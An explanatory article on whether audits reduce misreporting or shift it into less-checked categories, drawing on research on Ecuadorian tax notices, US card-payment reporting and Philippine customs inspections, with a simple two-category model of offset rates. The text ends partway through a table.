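# Do audits reduce misreporting or move it into categories that pass review?

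## What does it mean for an audit to move misreporting?

An audit is a check of a report, or of the activity behind it, by someone other than the person or organisation that wrote the report. Tax authorities audit returns, government agencies audit the towns that spend public money, and employers audit expense claims. Audits often aim to reduce misreporting, which means stating an amount, label or reason that the reporter knows is false. A person who expects an audit has a motive to stop misreporting. But few audits cover everything with equal care, so the same person may instead move the false claim to where the auditor seldom looks.

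Researchers disagree about how often enforcement against one kind of offence pushes offenders into another, a concern in the study of crime since at least the 1970s. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, observed that most earlier studies had found little or no such movement, but argued that it can be large when enforcement targets only one of several methods. He studied smuggling into the Philippines. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, reviewed the research on bribery and theft by officials and concluded that anti-corruption policies often lose part of their effect as officials find other ways to profit. By contrast, Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, found that audits of federal money in Brazil also led mayors to make fewer discretionary appointments, although the auditors did not directly check hiring.

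The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Some laws place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute (the calculation that computer chips perform), so someone has to count that compute and decide which category it belongs in. The evidence on whether audits move misreporting comes from public finance and organisations, so applying it to compute is an argument by analogy.

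### Reviewed and less reviewed categories

A reviewed category is a line, form or procedure that an audit checks closely, and a less reviewed category is one it checks lightly or not at all. Sometimes policy determines the difference, as when an agency decides to inspect only large contracts. Often the difference depends on what the auditor can easily find out.

In taxation, the cheap source is third-party information, meaning records from someone other than the reporter, such as an employer, a bank or a customer. If an employer tells the tax authority what it paid a worker, the worker gains little by declaring a lower salary. The authority can also add up what a firm's customers say they bought from it to get a minimum for the firm's sales. Many tax researchers reserve the word "audit" for a full inspection and treat this matching as separate, but in both cases an outsider checks a report.

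Costs are harder to check than sales. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, point out that suppliers' records almost never cover all of a firm's costs. The records therefore show only the minimum a firm can have spent, and a firm that wants to pay less tax claims more than that. Without a full audit, the tax authority cannot tell an invented extra cost from a real one that no supplier reported.

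In a Danish experiment with randomised tax audits, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that a third party also reported and on 37 percent of the income that only they reported, according to Olken and Pande. The gap shows how much room for misreporting a less reviewed category can offer. It does not show that anyone moved a false claim from one kind of income to the other, since many people with self-reported income may never have had anything else to hide.

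### A worked example

Suppose an employee claims $1,000 a year in taxi fares for trips that never happened. The employer starts to check taxi receipts. The next year, the employee claims $200 in false taxi fares and $600 for client meals that never happened.

| False claims | Before the audit | After the audit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi fares (reviewed) | $1,000 | $200 | −$800 |
| Client meals (less reviewed) | $0 | $600 | +$600 |
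| Total | $1,000 | $800 | −$200 |

An auditor who looks only at taxis will record an 80 percent fall in misreporting, or $800, but the employer's total loss has fallen by only 20 percent, or $200. The $600 difference is displacement, the movement of misreporting or improper gain from a reviewed category to a less reviewed one because of an audit. Economists also call this the substitution effect of an audit.

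The offset rate measures this shift as the rise in the less reviewed category divided by the fall in the reviewed one, here 600/800, or 75 percent. The true reduction is the fall multiplied by one minus the offset rate, or 800 × (1 − 0.75) = 200.

At an offset rate of zero, none of the misreporting that left the taxi line reappears on other lines. At 100 percent, the employer loses as much as before and has also paid for the checks. The rate can in principle exceed 100 percent. In the model Carrillo and colleagues use, a firm that has to report more revenue may raise its reported costs by even more and declare less profit than it did at the start. The rate can also be negative if the employee gets scared and misreports less on other lines too, which is roughly the pattern Lauletta and colleagues found in Brazilian hiring.

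The figure is accurate only if it covers every category the misreporting could have moved into. If the employee also invented $150 of parking charges and nobody checked parking, the true reduction would be $50, and the 75 percent would make the audit look more effective than it was. The calculation also needs a common unit. It works for taxi fares and meals because both are measured in dollars, but it is hard to subtract a job for a cousin from stolen cement.

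### Three things that resemble displacement

Deterrence is the drop in misreporting that remains after subtracting any increase elsewhere. In the example, that is $200 of the $800. An audit can deter and displace misreporting at the same time, and someone who sees only the reviewed line cannot tell how much of the drop comes from each.

Correcting a mislabeled expense can produce the same figures as displacement. Suppose the employee really did spend $600 on client lunches but entered the bills under taxis by mistake. The audit reveals the mistake, and the employee moves the bills to meals. Taxi claims fall by $600 and meal claims rise by $600. The employer loses nothing and now has more accurate records.

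The reported figures may also shift because spending itself has changed. An employee who finds the new taxi paperwork tiresome might stop travelling across town and invite clients to lunch near the office instead. Taxi claims would fall and meal claims would rise, but every entry would be true, even if the change left the employer worse off. Researchers can sometimes rule out this explanation by the timing. The tax notices that Carrillo and colleagues studied in Ecuador concerned years that had already closed, so firms could only change how they reported their business in those years.

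### Where misreporting can go

Moving a false number to another line of the same report probably takes the least effort, because the reporter fills in the same form for the same reader and changes only which box holds the number. Client meals are one example. Another is the higher costs that Ecuadorian firms declared after the tax authority challenged their revenue. Because the form has a grand total, the auditor has some chance of noticing that one line grew as another shrank.

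That chance is smaller when the gain changes form. An official who can no longer pad an invoice may instead take the benefit as a favour or as a job for a relative. This happened in Indonesian villages, where Olken and Pande report that closer auditing of road spending reduced the missing money, but more relatives of project officials got work on the roads. Hiring a relative need not involve a false statement, so the accounts can be accurate even when an official gains improperly. The definition of displacement therefore has to cover improper gain as well as misreporting.

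People can also choose a different procedure before there is anything to report. Public bodies can often buy the same goods through an auction open to several suppliers or a direct contract with one. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that in Chile auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and that audits led public bodies to use auctions less. Auctions have more rules, so auditors have more steps to examine and officials have more chances to make a mistake. The finding is evidence that audits shifted purchases towards the less reviewed procedure, but because honest officials also have reason to avoid auctions, it doesn't show how much improper gain shifted with them.

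Lastly, misreporting can move to another place or another time. Importers in the Philippines had been using low-value shipments to avoid duty, and in 1990 the government extended inspections to such shipments from a group of Asian countries. Yang found that more goods from those countries then came in through export processing zones, where importers pay no duty, so both the place and the procedure changed.

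The evidence that audits shift misreporting to another time is weaker. If auditors arrive on known dates, a dishonest official could behave well until they leave. Lauletta and colleagues cite research from Puerto Rico in which predictable audits significantly reduced municipal corruption in the short term. If that effect fades, officials may have been waiting for the auditors to go, or their fear may have worn off. Neither explanation would show that they stole more afterwards to make up for what they had missed.

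### How researchers see what is hidden

Asking bystanders about corruption is a poor way to detect it. Olken and Pande describe a survey of Indonesian villagers about a local road project. A 10 percent increase in the money actually missing raised the probability that a villager reported any corruption by just 0.8 percent. Villagers were much better at spotting inflated prices than undelivered materials, which accounted for most of the theft.

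A more reliable method is to measure the same quantity again independently. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the official cost of village roads with engineers' estimates of what they actually cost to build. Some material is lost on any building site, so he also built short test roads where he knew nobody was stealing, and used them to adjust his measure so that normal losses didn't count as theft.

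When nobody can remeasure something, comparing two records of it may reveal misreporting. Olken and Pande call this "estimation by subtraction". In Uganda, researchers compared the school grants the central government sent with the amounts schools received, and found that 87 percent of the money was missing. If some schools kept poor records, part of that gap reflects missing paperwork rather than missing money. Other researchers compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports of the same products, and could distinguish between undervaluing goods, undercounting them, and declaring them under a heading with a lower tax.

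These methods estimate the amount of misreporting, but they don't show whether an audit changed it. Audited bodies usually differ from the rest because agencies tend to inspect the ones they already suspect. Choosing bodies by lottery removes this difference. From 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency selected municipalities at random in public draws held alongside the national lottery, so researchers could compare the municipalities drawn with those that were not. Selecting bodies by a cutoff score can work nearly as well. If an agency audits public bodies whose risk score is above a cutoff, those just above and just below it should be similar, so a gap that opens between them afterwards probably comes from the audit. Gerardino and colleagues used this method in Chile, though it reveals little about bodies far from the cutoff.

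Yang used imports from countries outside the inspection programme as a comparison group, because he had neither a lottery nor a cutoff. He subtracted the change in that group from the change in imports from inspected countries. In the taxi example, suppose that meal claims at a second office, where nobody checked taxis, also rose by $100 per employee that year, perhaps because restaurants had raised their prices. The audit would then account for $500 of the rise at the first office, and the offset rate would be 62.5 percent.

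These effects take time to appear, and displacement may take longer. Olken and Pande describe a scheme in India that tied nurses' pay to attendance. It worked for six months, but then the local health administration began excusing many more absences, and 18 months after the start the scheme no longer improved attendance. A study that ended within the first six months would have concluded that the scheme worked.

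### When a rise elsewhere is innocent

Even if an audit is proven to have caused a well-measured rise in a less reviewed category, the rise does not prove misreporting, because the new entries may be true ones that the reporter had earlier left out. A taxpayer would normally want to claim every cost, but Carrillo and colleagues give a reason why a firm might not. Tax officials told the researchers that they choose whom to audit largely by the profit a firm reports as a share of its revenue. A firm that hides revenue can keep that share from falling by hiding some real costs as well. Once the authority forces the firm to report the revenue, the firm has a strong reason to declare those costs, so some of the rise in reported costs will be real.

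Researchers look for patterns that are hard to explain innocently. One is new costs that track new revenue almost dollar for dollar, however large the sum. Another is a preference for headings that are hard to verify. Yang considered whether Philippine importers were only avoiding inspection delays, not evading duty. He reasoned that a delay costs about the same whatever the tariff, whereas the profit from evasion grows with the tariff. He found that the shift into duty-exempt zones was larger for products with higher tariffs.

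Such patterns make an innocent explanation less likely, but they don't show whether any particular claim is false. The meal claims in the taxi example are false by assumption. A real employer would see only that meal claims had risen by $600, and would have to ask the clients whether the meals took place.

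## Why would an audit move misreporting instead of ending it?

Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. The expected gain depends on what the offence brings in, how likely a conviction is and how heavy the punishment would be. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as burglary.

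Suppose an employee is considering a false expense claim for $1,000 and faces a $4,000 penalty if caught. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty costs $400 on average, so the claim is worth $600. If the employer starts checking and the chance rises to 30 percent, the average penalty is $1,200. The claim now loses $200 on average, so an employee who cares only about the average payoff won't file it.

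This calculation cannot produce displacement because it includes only one possible false claim and one chance of detection. When the claim is no longer worth making, the only alternative is honesty. Becker knew that he was simplifying. His equation for the number of offences a person commits has separate terms for the probability of conviction and the punishment, and a catch-all variable for everything else. In a footnote, he explains that the catch-all includes the risks and punishments attached to competing offences, and that offenders do substitute one offence for another. But he holds this variable constant when he derives the result that stricter enforcement reduces offences.

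In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax. In Carrillo and colleagues' version of the model, a firm chooses how much profit to declare, saves tax on whatever it hides, and faces some probability of having to pay that tax plus a penalty. Because profit is the only number it reports, the firm cannot declare more revenue on one line and offset it on another, as it could on a real tax return.

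To explain displacement, a model needs at least two categories and a reason why misreporting in one changes the benefit of misreporting in the other.

### One agent with several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled how to pay an agent who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Standardised tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of the proposal feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

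In the model, that fear is justified if the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that more work on one makes further work on the other harder for the teacher, perhaps because the day is short. A bonus for basic skills then draws effort away from everything else. If work on one task doesn't affect how hard the other is, the bonus doesn't change the effort spent on the second task. If work on one makes the other easier, the tasks are complements and the bonus increases effort on both.

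Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a measurable task less when it competes with one that nobody can measure, and sometimes should pay no bonus at all. In their example, a homeowner could pay a builder extra for finishing on time but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price.

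An audit has the opposite effect to a bonus because it pushes misreporting out of the category the auditor can check. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2014) state in *Tax Me if You Can* that monitoring one part of an agent's behaviour may shift bad behaviour to another part.

The agent also has to control both categories to move misreporting between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if different teachers taught basic skills and higher-level thinking, a bonus for the first would no longer pull anyone away from the second. By the same reasoning, an employee who may claim taxis but not meals can't move a false taxi fare to the meals line, unless a colleague who may claim meals helps.

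### A model with two categories

A small model shows how much misreporting moves and what the amount depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let x₁ be the amount that an agent misreports in the reviewed category and x₂ the amount in the less reviewed one. The agent keeps all of it, so the gain is x₁ + x₂. Against that stand the expected costs of detection and concealment:

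(a₁/2)x₁² + (a₂/2)x₂² + c·x₁·x₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ measure how quickly risk grows with the amount of misreporting in each category. Because the amounts are squared, small false claims carry little risk and large ones carry disproportionately more. An audit of the first category raises a₁. The number c corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's link between tasks. When c is positive, each false claim in one category makes false claims in the other riskier.

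The agent adds to each category until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when both of these equations hold:

a₁x₁ + c·x₂ = 1

a₂x₂ + c·x₁ = 1

With a₁ = a₂ = 2 and c = 1, the agent misreports 1/3 in each category. If an audit doubles a₁ to 4, misreporting falls to 1/7 in the reviewed category and rises to 3/7 in the less reviewed one. The rise of 2/21 is half the fall of 4/21, so the offset rate is 50 percent. Misreporting in the reviewed category falls by 57 percent, but total misreporting falls by only 14 percent, from 2/3 to 4/7.

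The offset rate comes from the second equation, which rearranges to x₂ = (1 − c·x₁)/a₂. Each unit of misreporting that leaves the first category therefore adds c/a₂ units to the second, or 1/2 in this example. Since a₁ does not appear in that ratio, a stricter audit of the first category removes more misreporting from it but does not change the offset rate. Lowering the rate would require checking the second category more closely, which raises a₂, or weakening the link between the two categories, which lowers c.

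Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus contains the same ratio. The employer starts with the value of extra work on the measured task, then subtracts the value of work on the unmeasured task multiplied by the rate at which measured work crowds it out. An organisation could make the same subtraction when deciding how much to spend on an audit.

The results depend heavily on c. In every row of the table, the audit raises a₁ from 2 to 4 and leaves a₂ at 2.

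| Case | Reviewed amount | Less reviewed amount | Total | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1/3 → 1/7 | 1/3 → 3/7 | 2/3 → 4/7 | 50% |
| c = 0 | 1/2 → 1/4 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1 → 3/4 | 0% |
| c = −1 | 1 → 3/7 | 1 → 5/7 | 2 → 8/7 | −50% |
| c = 1, total fixed at 2/3 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 2/3 → 2/3 | 100% |

A positive c is plausible wherever something limits the two categories jointly. For example, a manager may become suspicious when an employee's total expenses look high, whatever they are for. Each false taxi fare then reduces how much the employee can falsely claim for meals without raising suspicion, and when the false fares stop, the employee can falsely claim more for meals.

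When c is zero, the categories are unconnected. This might be true of an employee who pads expense claims at work and overstates the value of a stolen bicycle to an insurer. The employee was already overstating the bicycle's value by as much as seemed safe, and stricter checks at work don't make a larger overstatement safer.

A negative c means that the false claims support each other. Someone who invents a business trip needs to claim a taxi fare, a hotel bill and some meals, because any one would look odd without the rest. Checking taxi fares makes the whole trip harder to fake, so there are fewer false hotel and meal claims too.

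But misreporting can fall in both categories even when c is positive, because the audit may lead the agent to expect checks everywhere, which would raise a₂ as well as a₁. If both go from 2 to 4 while c stays at 1, misreporting falls from 1/3 to 1/5 in each category even though the two are substitutes. The fall in Brazilian mayors' discretionary appointments could reflect either a negative c or a broader expectation of checks.

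The model yields definite results partly because its cost formula is simple. In *Multiple Modes of Tax Evasion*, Martinez-Vazquez and Rider (2005) studied taxpayers with more than one way to evade and found that theory alone could not determine how a higher chance of detection affects evasion, even of the kind the tax authority targets. Their estimates from American tax returns for 1985 suggest that the two kinds of evasion they examined were substitutes.

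### When the agent has a target

The last row of the table describes an agent who needs a particular total, such as an official who owes a superior a fixed sum every month or a manager who has promised investors a certain profit. Every unit the audit removes from one category then has to reappear in the other, so the offset rate is 100 percent. The agent is still worse off because the new mixture is riskier, which lowers the gain net of expected costs from 1/3 to 5/18.

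Taxpayers can end up in the same position without any fixed need for money. Carrillo and colleagues describe an earlier model by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez in which some income appears in third-party records and the rest does not. For example, a woman with a $50,000 salary might want to declare a total income of $40,000. Once her employer reports the salary, she has to declare all of it. If the rules let her deduct losses from a side business that nobody else reports on, she can invent a $10,000 loss and pay the same tax as before. Kleven and colleagues call this full crowd-out. It does not occur if the law disallows such losses, or if low self-reported income makes an audit more likely.

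Carrillo and colleagues prove a similar result for firms. If a firm's chance of detection and its penalty depend only on its declared profit (revenue minus costs), then forcing it to report more revenue raises no extra tax. The firm adds the same amount to its reported costs, which leaves its declared profit, tax and risk unchanged. Suppliers' records don't prevent this, because they set only a minimum for reported costs.

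### A firm that watches its profit rate

The Ecuadorian tax authority also looks at the profit rate, which is declared profit as a share of reported revenue. A profit of $100 is more believable on revenue of $1,000 than on revenue of $1,000,000. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, the chance of detection therefore falls as the declared profit rate rises.

A firm with $1,000,000 in revenue and $800,000 in costs has a true profit of $200,000. If it wants to declare only $50,000, it could report all its revenue and inflate its costs to $950,000, for a profit rate of 5 percent. Or it could report revenue of $50,000 and no costs, for a rate of 100 percent. The tax is the same, but the second return is less likely to attract an audit. In the model, firms without third-party information choose the second option. The result is extreme, and the 2014 draft acknowledges that a profit rate can also look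 suspiciously high.

Next, the tax authority begins to compare returns with third-party information, in this case what customers say they bought. If a firm reports less revenue than the customers' total, its chance of detection jumps to the highest level the authority can achieve. A firm that decides to comply therefore reports exactly the customers' total, since reporting more would lower the profit rate for no benefit.

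The firm then chooses what costs to report. Higher costs reduce its tax, but they also lower its profit rate, which makes an audit more likely. That risk might stop the firm from offsetting the whole increase it has just conceded, depending on how strongly auditors react to the profit rate. If the authority can carry out few audits, or if honest firms differ so much in profitability that a low rate is weak evidence of misreporting, higher costs hardly change the chance of detection and the firm offsets nearly all of the increase. The nearly complete offset in Ecuador is consistent with such weak enforcement.

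A firm may also ignore the authority. If officials seldom punish the discrepancies they find, and correcting a return takes time and money, some firms will leave their returns as they are, and the audit will neither reduce their misreporting nor move it to another category.

An invented example shows how the offset rate can exceed 100 percent. A firm that declares no profit has a 40 percent chance of being caught evading tax, and that chance falls in a straight line to zero as declared profit rises to equal revenue. A firm that is caught pays the missing tax plus a penalty of the same amount. The tax rate is 25 percent, and the firm cares only about its average outcome. Customers' records at first account for $400,000 of its sales, then the authority adds credit card data and the recorded sales rise to $600,000.

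| | Records show $400,000 | Records show $600,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $400,000 | $600,000 | +$200,000 |
| Reported costs | $350,000 | $575,000 | +$225,000 |
| Declared profit | $50,000 | $25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Hidden profit | $150,000 | $175,000 | +$25,000 |
| Chance of detection | 35% | 38% | +3 points |
| Expected gain from evasion | $11,250 | $10,208 | −$1,042 |

The figures are the firm's best choices under these assumptions. Its costs rise by more than its revenue, giving an offset rate of 112.5 percent, so the firm declares less profit when the authority has better information. Declaring more profit protects the firm by raising its profit rate, but each extra dollar raises that rate less when revenue is larger, so the firm has less reason to declare it. The higher chance of detection has the opposite effect and gives the firm more reason to report honestly.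 The net result depends on how sharply the chance of detection changes with the profit rate, and a different curve could reverse it.

In this example, the firm's reported revenue has moved closer to the true $1,000,000 and its reported costs have moved closer to the true $800,000. Every dollar of the new costs may be real. But declared profit has fallen further below the true $200,000. An auditor who scored each line separately would see an improvement on both, even though the firm is hiding more profit than before.

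The same reasoning in the draft implies that if a firm is hiding real costs to look small, the authority may gain by making it report more of them. The firm will then also raise its reported revenue to protect its profit rate, and Carrillo and colleagues found in simulations that its declared profit can go up.

### Must displacement be partial?

Displacement may cancel the whole benefit of an audit, although a plausible argument suggests it can't. Before the audit, the agent could already have misreported more in the less reviewed category but chose not to. That category must therefore have been the worse option at the margin, so an agent pushed into it should end up with less.

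The argument is right about the agent's gain if the audit makes one option worse and improves none of the others. Any option the agent chooses after the audit was available before it at no greater risk, and the agent preferred a different one. In the table above, the firm's expected gain falls by about $1,000 even though its offset rate is over 100 percent.

The proviso can fail because some people don't know about the second way to misreport until an audit sends them looking for it. An accountant who receives a notice about revenue may discover only then how rarely anyone questions administrative costs. If the discovery is valuable enough, the client could end up better off than without the audit.

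Limiting the agent's gain also doesn't limit the amount misreported. In the same table, the firm hides $25,000 more profit but gains less from doing so, because hiding it has become riskier. The same thing can happen when the agent keeps a smaller share of the money on the second route. For example, an employee might keep all of $1,000 in false taxi fares until the employer starts checking taxis. If the employee then submits $1,600 in false restaurant bills and the restaurant owner demands half, the employee keeps $800. The employee gains $200 less than before, and the employer loses $600 more.

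The two-category model behaves the same way. When the agent keeps everything, it uses both categories only if c is smaller than a₂, so the offset rate stays below 100 percent. If the agent keeps only half of each false unit in the second category, it can use both categories even when c is larger than a₂, and the offset rate can then go above 100 percent.

The harm to other people depends even less on what the agent gains. Becker used one function for the harm an offence does to others and another for the offender's gain. He also counted the time and money that thieves put into stealing as a loss to society, and switching to a more laborious method could increase that loss. A builder who can no longer add $1,000 to an invoice might save $600 by leaving steel out of a town's bridge. The builder is then $400 worse off than before the audit, but the bridge may collapse.

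## When tax authorities check income, do taxpayers inflate costs?

Firms in Ecuador pay tax on profit, so hiding a dollar of revenue saves them as much tax as inventing a dollar of costs. Before 2011, the tax authority compared returns with outside records only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. It then began to check revenue on a large scale, while most costs stayed as hard to check as before. Carrillo and colleagues had the returns that firms filed before and after the check, so they could see how reported revenue and costs changed.

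### Notices about missing revenue

The authority's information came mostly from other firms, which have to list their suppliers and the amount they bought from each to deduct their purchases. It also had credit card, customs and bank records. None of these sources cover a shop's cash sales to the public, so their total is a minimum estimate of a firm's revenue. In 24 percent of returns for 2009 and 2010, it was still higher than the revenue the firm had declared.

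In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices about returns for 2008, 2009 and 2010. It chose firms partly by the size of the gap between their declared revenue and the outside records. The median gap was $42,000 in the first round and about $65,000 in the other two. Each notice asked the firm to file a corrected return, which it could do without sending further documents.

Most firms did nothing, and between 11 and 19 percent filed a corrected return, depending on the round. Some emails never arrived, and firms had little to fear from ignoring those that did. By law, the authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if an official had delivered the notice in person, and it lacked the resources to do that thousands of times. Firms with large gaps were about as likely to respond as firms with small ones.

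In the rounds for 2009 and 2010, the notice included the authority's figure for the firm's revenue. Firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between that figure and what they had first declared, and more than a third of the firms that filed a correction matched the authority's figure exactly. The notices about 2008 mentioned a gap but not its size. Firms in that round raised their revenue by 36 cents per dollar of the gap, and 6 percent matched the authority's figure exactly.

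Firms seem to have conceded what they thought the authority could prove, and those that had to guess this amount guessed low. If the notices had only reminded honest firms to recheck their books, both groups should have corrected their revenue by similar amounts. The authority selected firms somewhat differently in the first round, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference between the groups is large. Firms that matched the official figure exactly were probably still hiding some revenue, because that figure was a minimum.

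Firms also raised their reported costs, on average by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. The figure was 94 cents for 2008, 103 cents for 2009 and 99 cents for 2010. Firms that corrected their revenue by less than $250,000 offset slightly less, about 90 cents per dollar. Firms most often raised the "Other Administrative Costs" line.

### What the offset did to tax revenue

Suppose the authority finds a gap of $100,000 and the firm behaves like the average firm that raised its revenue. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15 percent of their profit to their employees and then pay 25 percent tax on the rest.

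| | If costs had not changed | With the added costs |
|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | $93,000 | $93,000 |
| Added costs | $0 | $89,280 |
| Added profit | $93,000 | $3,720 |
| Employees' share (15%) | $13,950 | $558 |
| Added tax (25% of the rest) | about $19,800 | about $790 |

The offset removes 96 percent of the extra tax and the same proportion of the employees' share. The estimate of 96 cents has a margin of error of about three cents either way. Because so little profit is left, the extra tax could be anywhere from about $140 to about $1,360.

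The notices brought in about $2 million in total. The rounds for 2009 and 2010 would have raised around $23 million if every firm that filed a correction had matched the official figure and left its reported costs unchanged, and $193 million if every firm that received a notice had done the same.

Better enforcement of the notices would have achieved little unless the authority could also check costs. In these totals, nonresponse looks like a much larger loss than the offset, because $170 million separates the firms that responded from the full list. But the firms that didn't respond could have raised their costs too, and at an offset rate of 96 percent, a full response would have brought in only about $8 million.

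### Were the new costs real?

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that honest corrections explain most of the new costs. Some might still be honest. For example, a firm that had misplaced one branch's records would have left out that branch's sales and expenses, and the notice would have prompted it to add both.

The omissions were too large to overlook easily. Over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000. Of the firms that later raised their declared revenue, 38 percent had originally declared none, and a business is unlikely to forget all of its sales.

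The profit rates don't fit that explanation either. If a firm that usually keeps 20 cents of each dollar it earns forgot to report a branch, that branch should have a fairly similar profit rate. Firms with high declared profit rates should therefore also have had high profit rates on their corrections. The correlation between the two rates was −0.01, which is practically zero.

Honest mistakes are also an unlikely explanation because many firms raised their reported revenue and costs by almost equal amounts, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of dollars each. To do this by mistake, a firm would have had to get its profit right the first time while leaving out large parts of both its revenue and its costs. When firms added costs, they more often chose expenses that are hard to verify, such as legal and consulting services, than production costs.

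This is strong evidence against forgetfulness, but weaker evidence against the possibility that firms had deliberately left out real costs along with real sales to keep their profit rate from looking suspiciously low. But if all the new costs were real, the hidden sales had earned almost no profit, and hiding them would have saved little tax. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably false, but they cannot say what share.

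Their design has no control group. They compare each firm's corrected return with its earlier one and assume that the firm would not have changed its return without a notice. That assumption looks safe because fewer than 1 percent of firms that received no notice changed an old return in the same period, and those that did showed no matching rise in revenue and costs.

The 96 percent may not apply to the firms that didn't respond. Firms had more reason to ignore the email if they couldn't easily offset their new revenue with new costs. If many ignored it for that reason, the offset rate among the firms that responded is higher than it would have been among all the firms on the list. Officials also said they were following up on suspicious corrections, so later audits may have reversed some of the offsets.

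### Card payments in the United States

The United States began a similar check in 2011. Companies that process card and online payments, such as Visa and PayPal, had to report each business's receipts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on a new form, the 1099-K, but nobody had to report the business's expenses. The IRS had reason to expect a large effect, because it estimated that in 2006 people correctly reported 99 percent of the wages that employers also reported and withheld tax from, but only 44 percent of income with little or no outside reporting.

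*Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) used the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. Across all those who received the new form reporting their card sales, its effect on declared receipts was small. However, the form gave only some businesses a reason to declare more. An owner with $60,000 in card sales and $40,000 in cash sales who had always declared the full $100,000 would have nothing to change. If the same owner had declared only $45,000, they would now have to declare at least $60,000, but could still hide the cash.

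The owners who reacted should therefore be among those who declared about as much as the form showed. Roughly 10 percent of businesses that received the form declared receipts within 5 percent of the amount on it. Slemrod and colleagues compared this group with businesses whose card sales were less than half of their declared receipts, and adjusted for the two groups' different growth rates before 2011.

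In the group close to the form's total, the new reporting raised declared receipts by up to 24 percent among owners who already filed a business return. Their declared expenses rose by up to 13 percent, mainly on the "Other Expenses" line. The form also led up to 30 percent of the group to file a business return for the first time.

Slemrod and colleagues conclude that these owners offset much of the increase in receipts. The percentages alone don't give an offset rate, because they apply to different amounts. For a business with $100,000 in receipts and $80,000 in expenses, they would mean an extra $24,000 in receipts and $10,400 in expenses, or an offset of 43 percent. But both growth rates are the highest of several estimates, and they are averages across businesses of very different sizes, so the offset in dollars may have been higher or lower.

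More tellingly, some owners declared expenses exactly equal to their receipts, leaving no profit to tax. This was especially common among those whose receipts equalled the amount on the form, and much more common among recipients who had not filed a business return in earlier years. Coincidence might explain a few exact matches, but not so many among businesses that had just come to the attention of the IRS.

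The American evidence is still less direct than the Ecuadorian. An online shop that takes no cash would honestly declare exactly the receipts shown on the form, so the group that declared close to the form's total includes people who had nothing to hide. The American returns were also for current years, when a business whose sales really grew would normally have higher costs too, whereas the Ecuadorian firms were amending returns for years that had already ended. Slemrod and colleagues had no audit results to separate real expenses from false ones.

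The researchers also could not see whether owners encouraged customers to pay in cash, perhaps by offering a discount, which would have moved sales out of the reviewed category. They found one sign that moving sales was hard. Payment networks such as PayPal had to report a business only if it had more than $20,000 in sales and more than 200 transactions in a year, yet businesses did not cluster just below those limits.

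### Moving goods to another route

A firm taxed on profit can offset revenue with costs. An importer pays duty on the value of the goods and can't deduct costs, but can choose how the goods enter the country, and some routes get fewer checks.

In the Philippines, the government paid private inspectors to examine goods from certain Asian countries before they left port. Until 1990, shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting a large order into several small shipments or by understating the value of a single one. In May 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500. The share of imports with a declared value between $500 and $2,500 then rose sharply, as importers kept their shipments under the new limit. When the government lowered the limit to $500 in November, that share fell just as sharply.

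Importers then turned to the duty-free export processing zones, as Yang found by comparing the nine inspected countries with the rest.

| Share of imports by value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500–$5,000, inspected countries | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Shipments of $500–$5,000, other countries | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Export processing zones, inspected countries | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Export processing zones, other countries | 5.2% | 5.7% |

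Yang also ran the comparison with each country's products weighted by how much of them the Philippines had imported before the change. The small shipments' share of imports then fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the other countries, and the zone shipments' share rose by 2.7. Taken literally, these estimates imply an offset rate of about 160 percent, but the estimate for the total is imprecise, and Yang concludes only that he can't rule out that total use of these routes stayed the same. Some of the movement was also legal. A manufacturer that had been smuggling in its materials could have moved its factory into a zone, where the materials were exempt from duty as long as it used them there.

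Yang attributes the size of the shift to the different costs and risks of the two routes. Splitting an order takes little preparation, but the importer pays for extra packaging and paperwork every time, and a customs officer may notice a stream of identical small parcels. Using a zone takes more preparation because only licensed firms can import into one, so the importer has to set up a business there or find a licensed firm that will cooperate. After that, each shipment is cheap and attracts little attention.

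An invented example based on his model shows how this can increase smuggling. An importer owes $100,000 in duty. By splitting orders, it can evade $50,000 at a cost of $25,000 in expenses and risk, so it gains $25,000. It could evade about $83,000 through a zone, but after $20,000 in startup costs and about $42,000 in other costs, it would gain only about $22,000. It therefore splits its orders. Then the government makes splitting riskier, so the importer could gain at most $20,000 that way. It switches to the zone and evades about $83,000 in duty instead of $50,000, although it gains less than before.

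The model also predicts that large importers will switch more readily, because they can spread the cost of getting started over more goods. Yang had no data on individual importers, but he found that the shift was larger for products the country imported in greater quantities.

He then estimated what the lower limit did to the government's budget over the 15 months from December 1990.

| Effect of the lower limit | Millions of dollars |
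|---|---|
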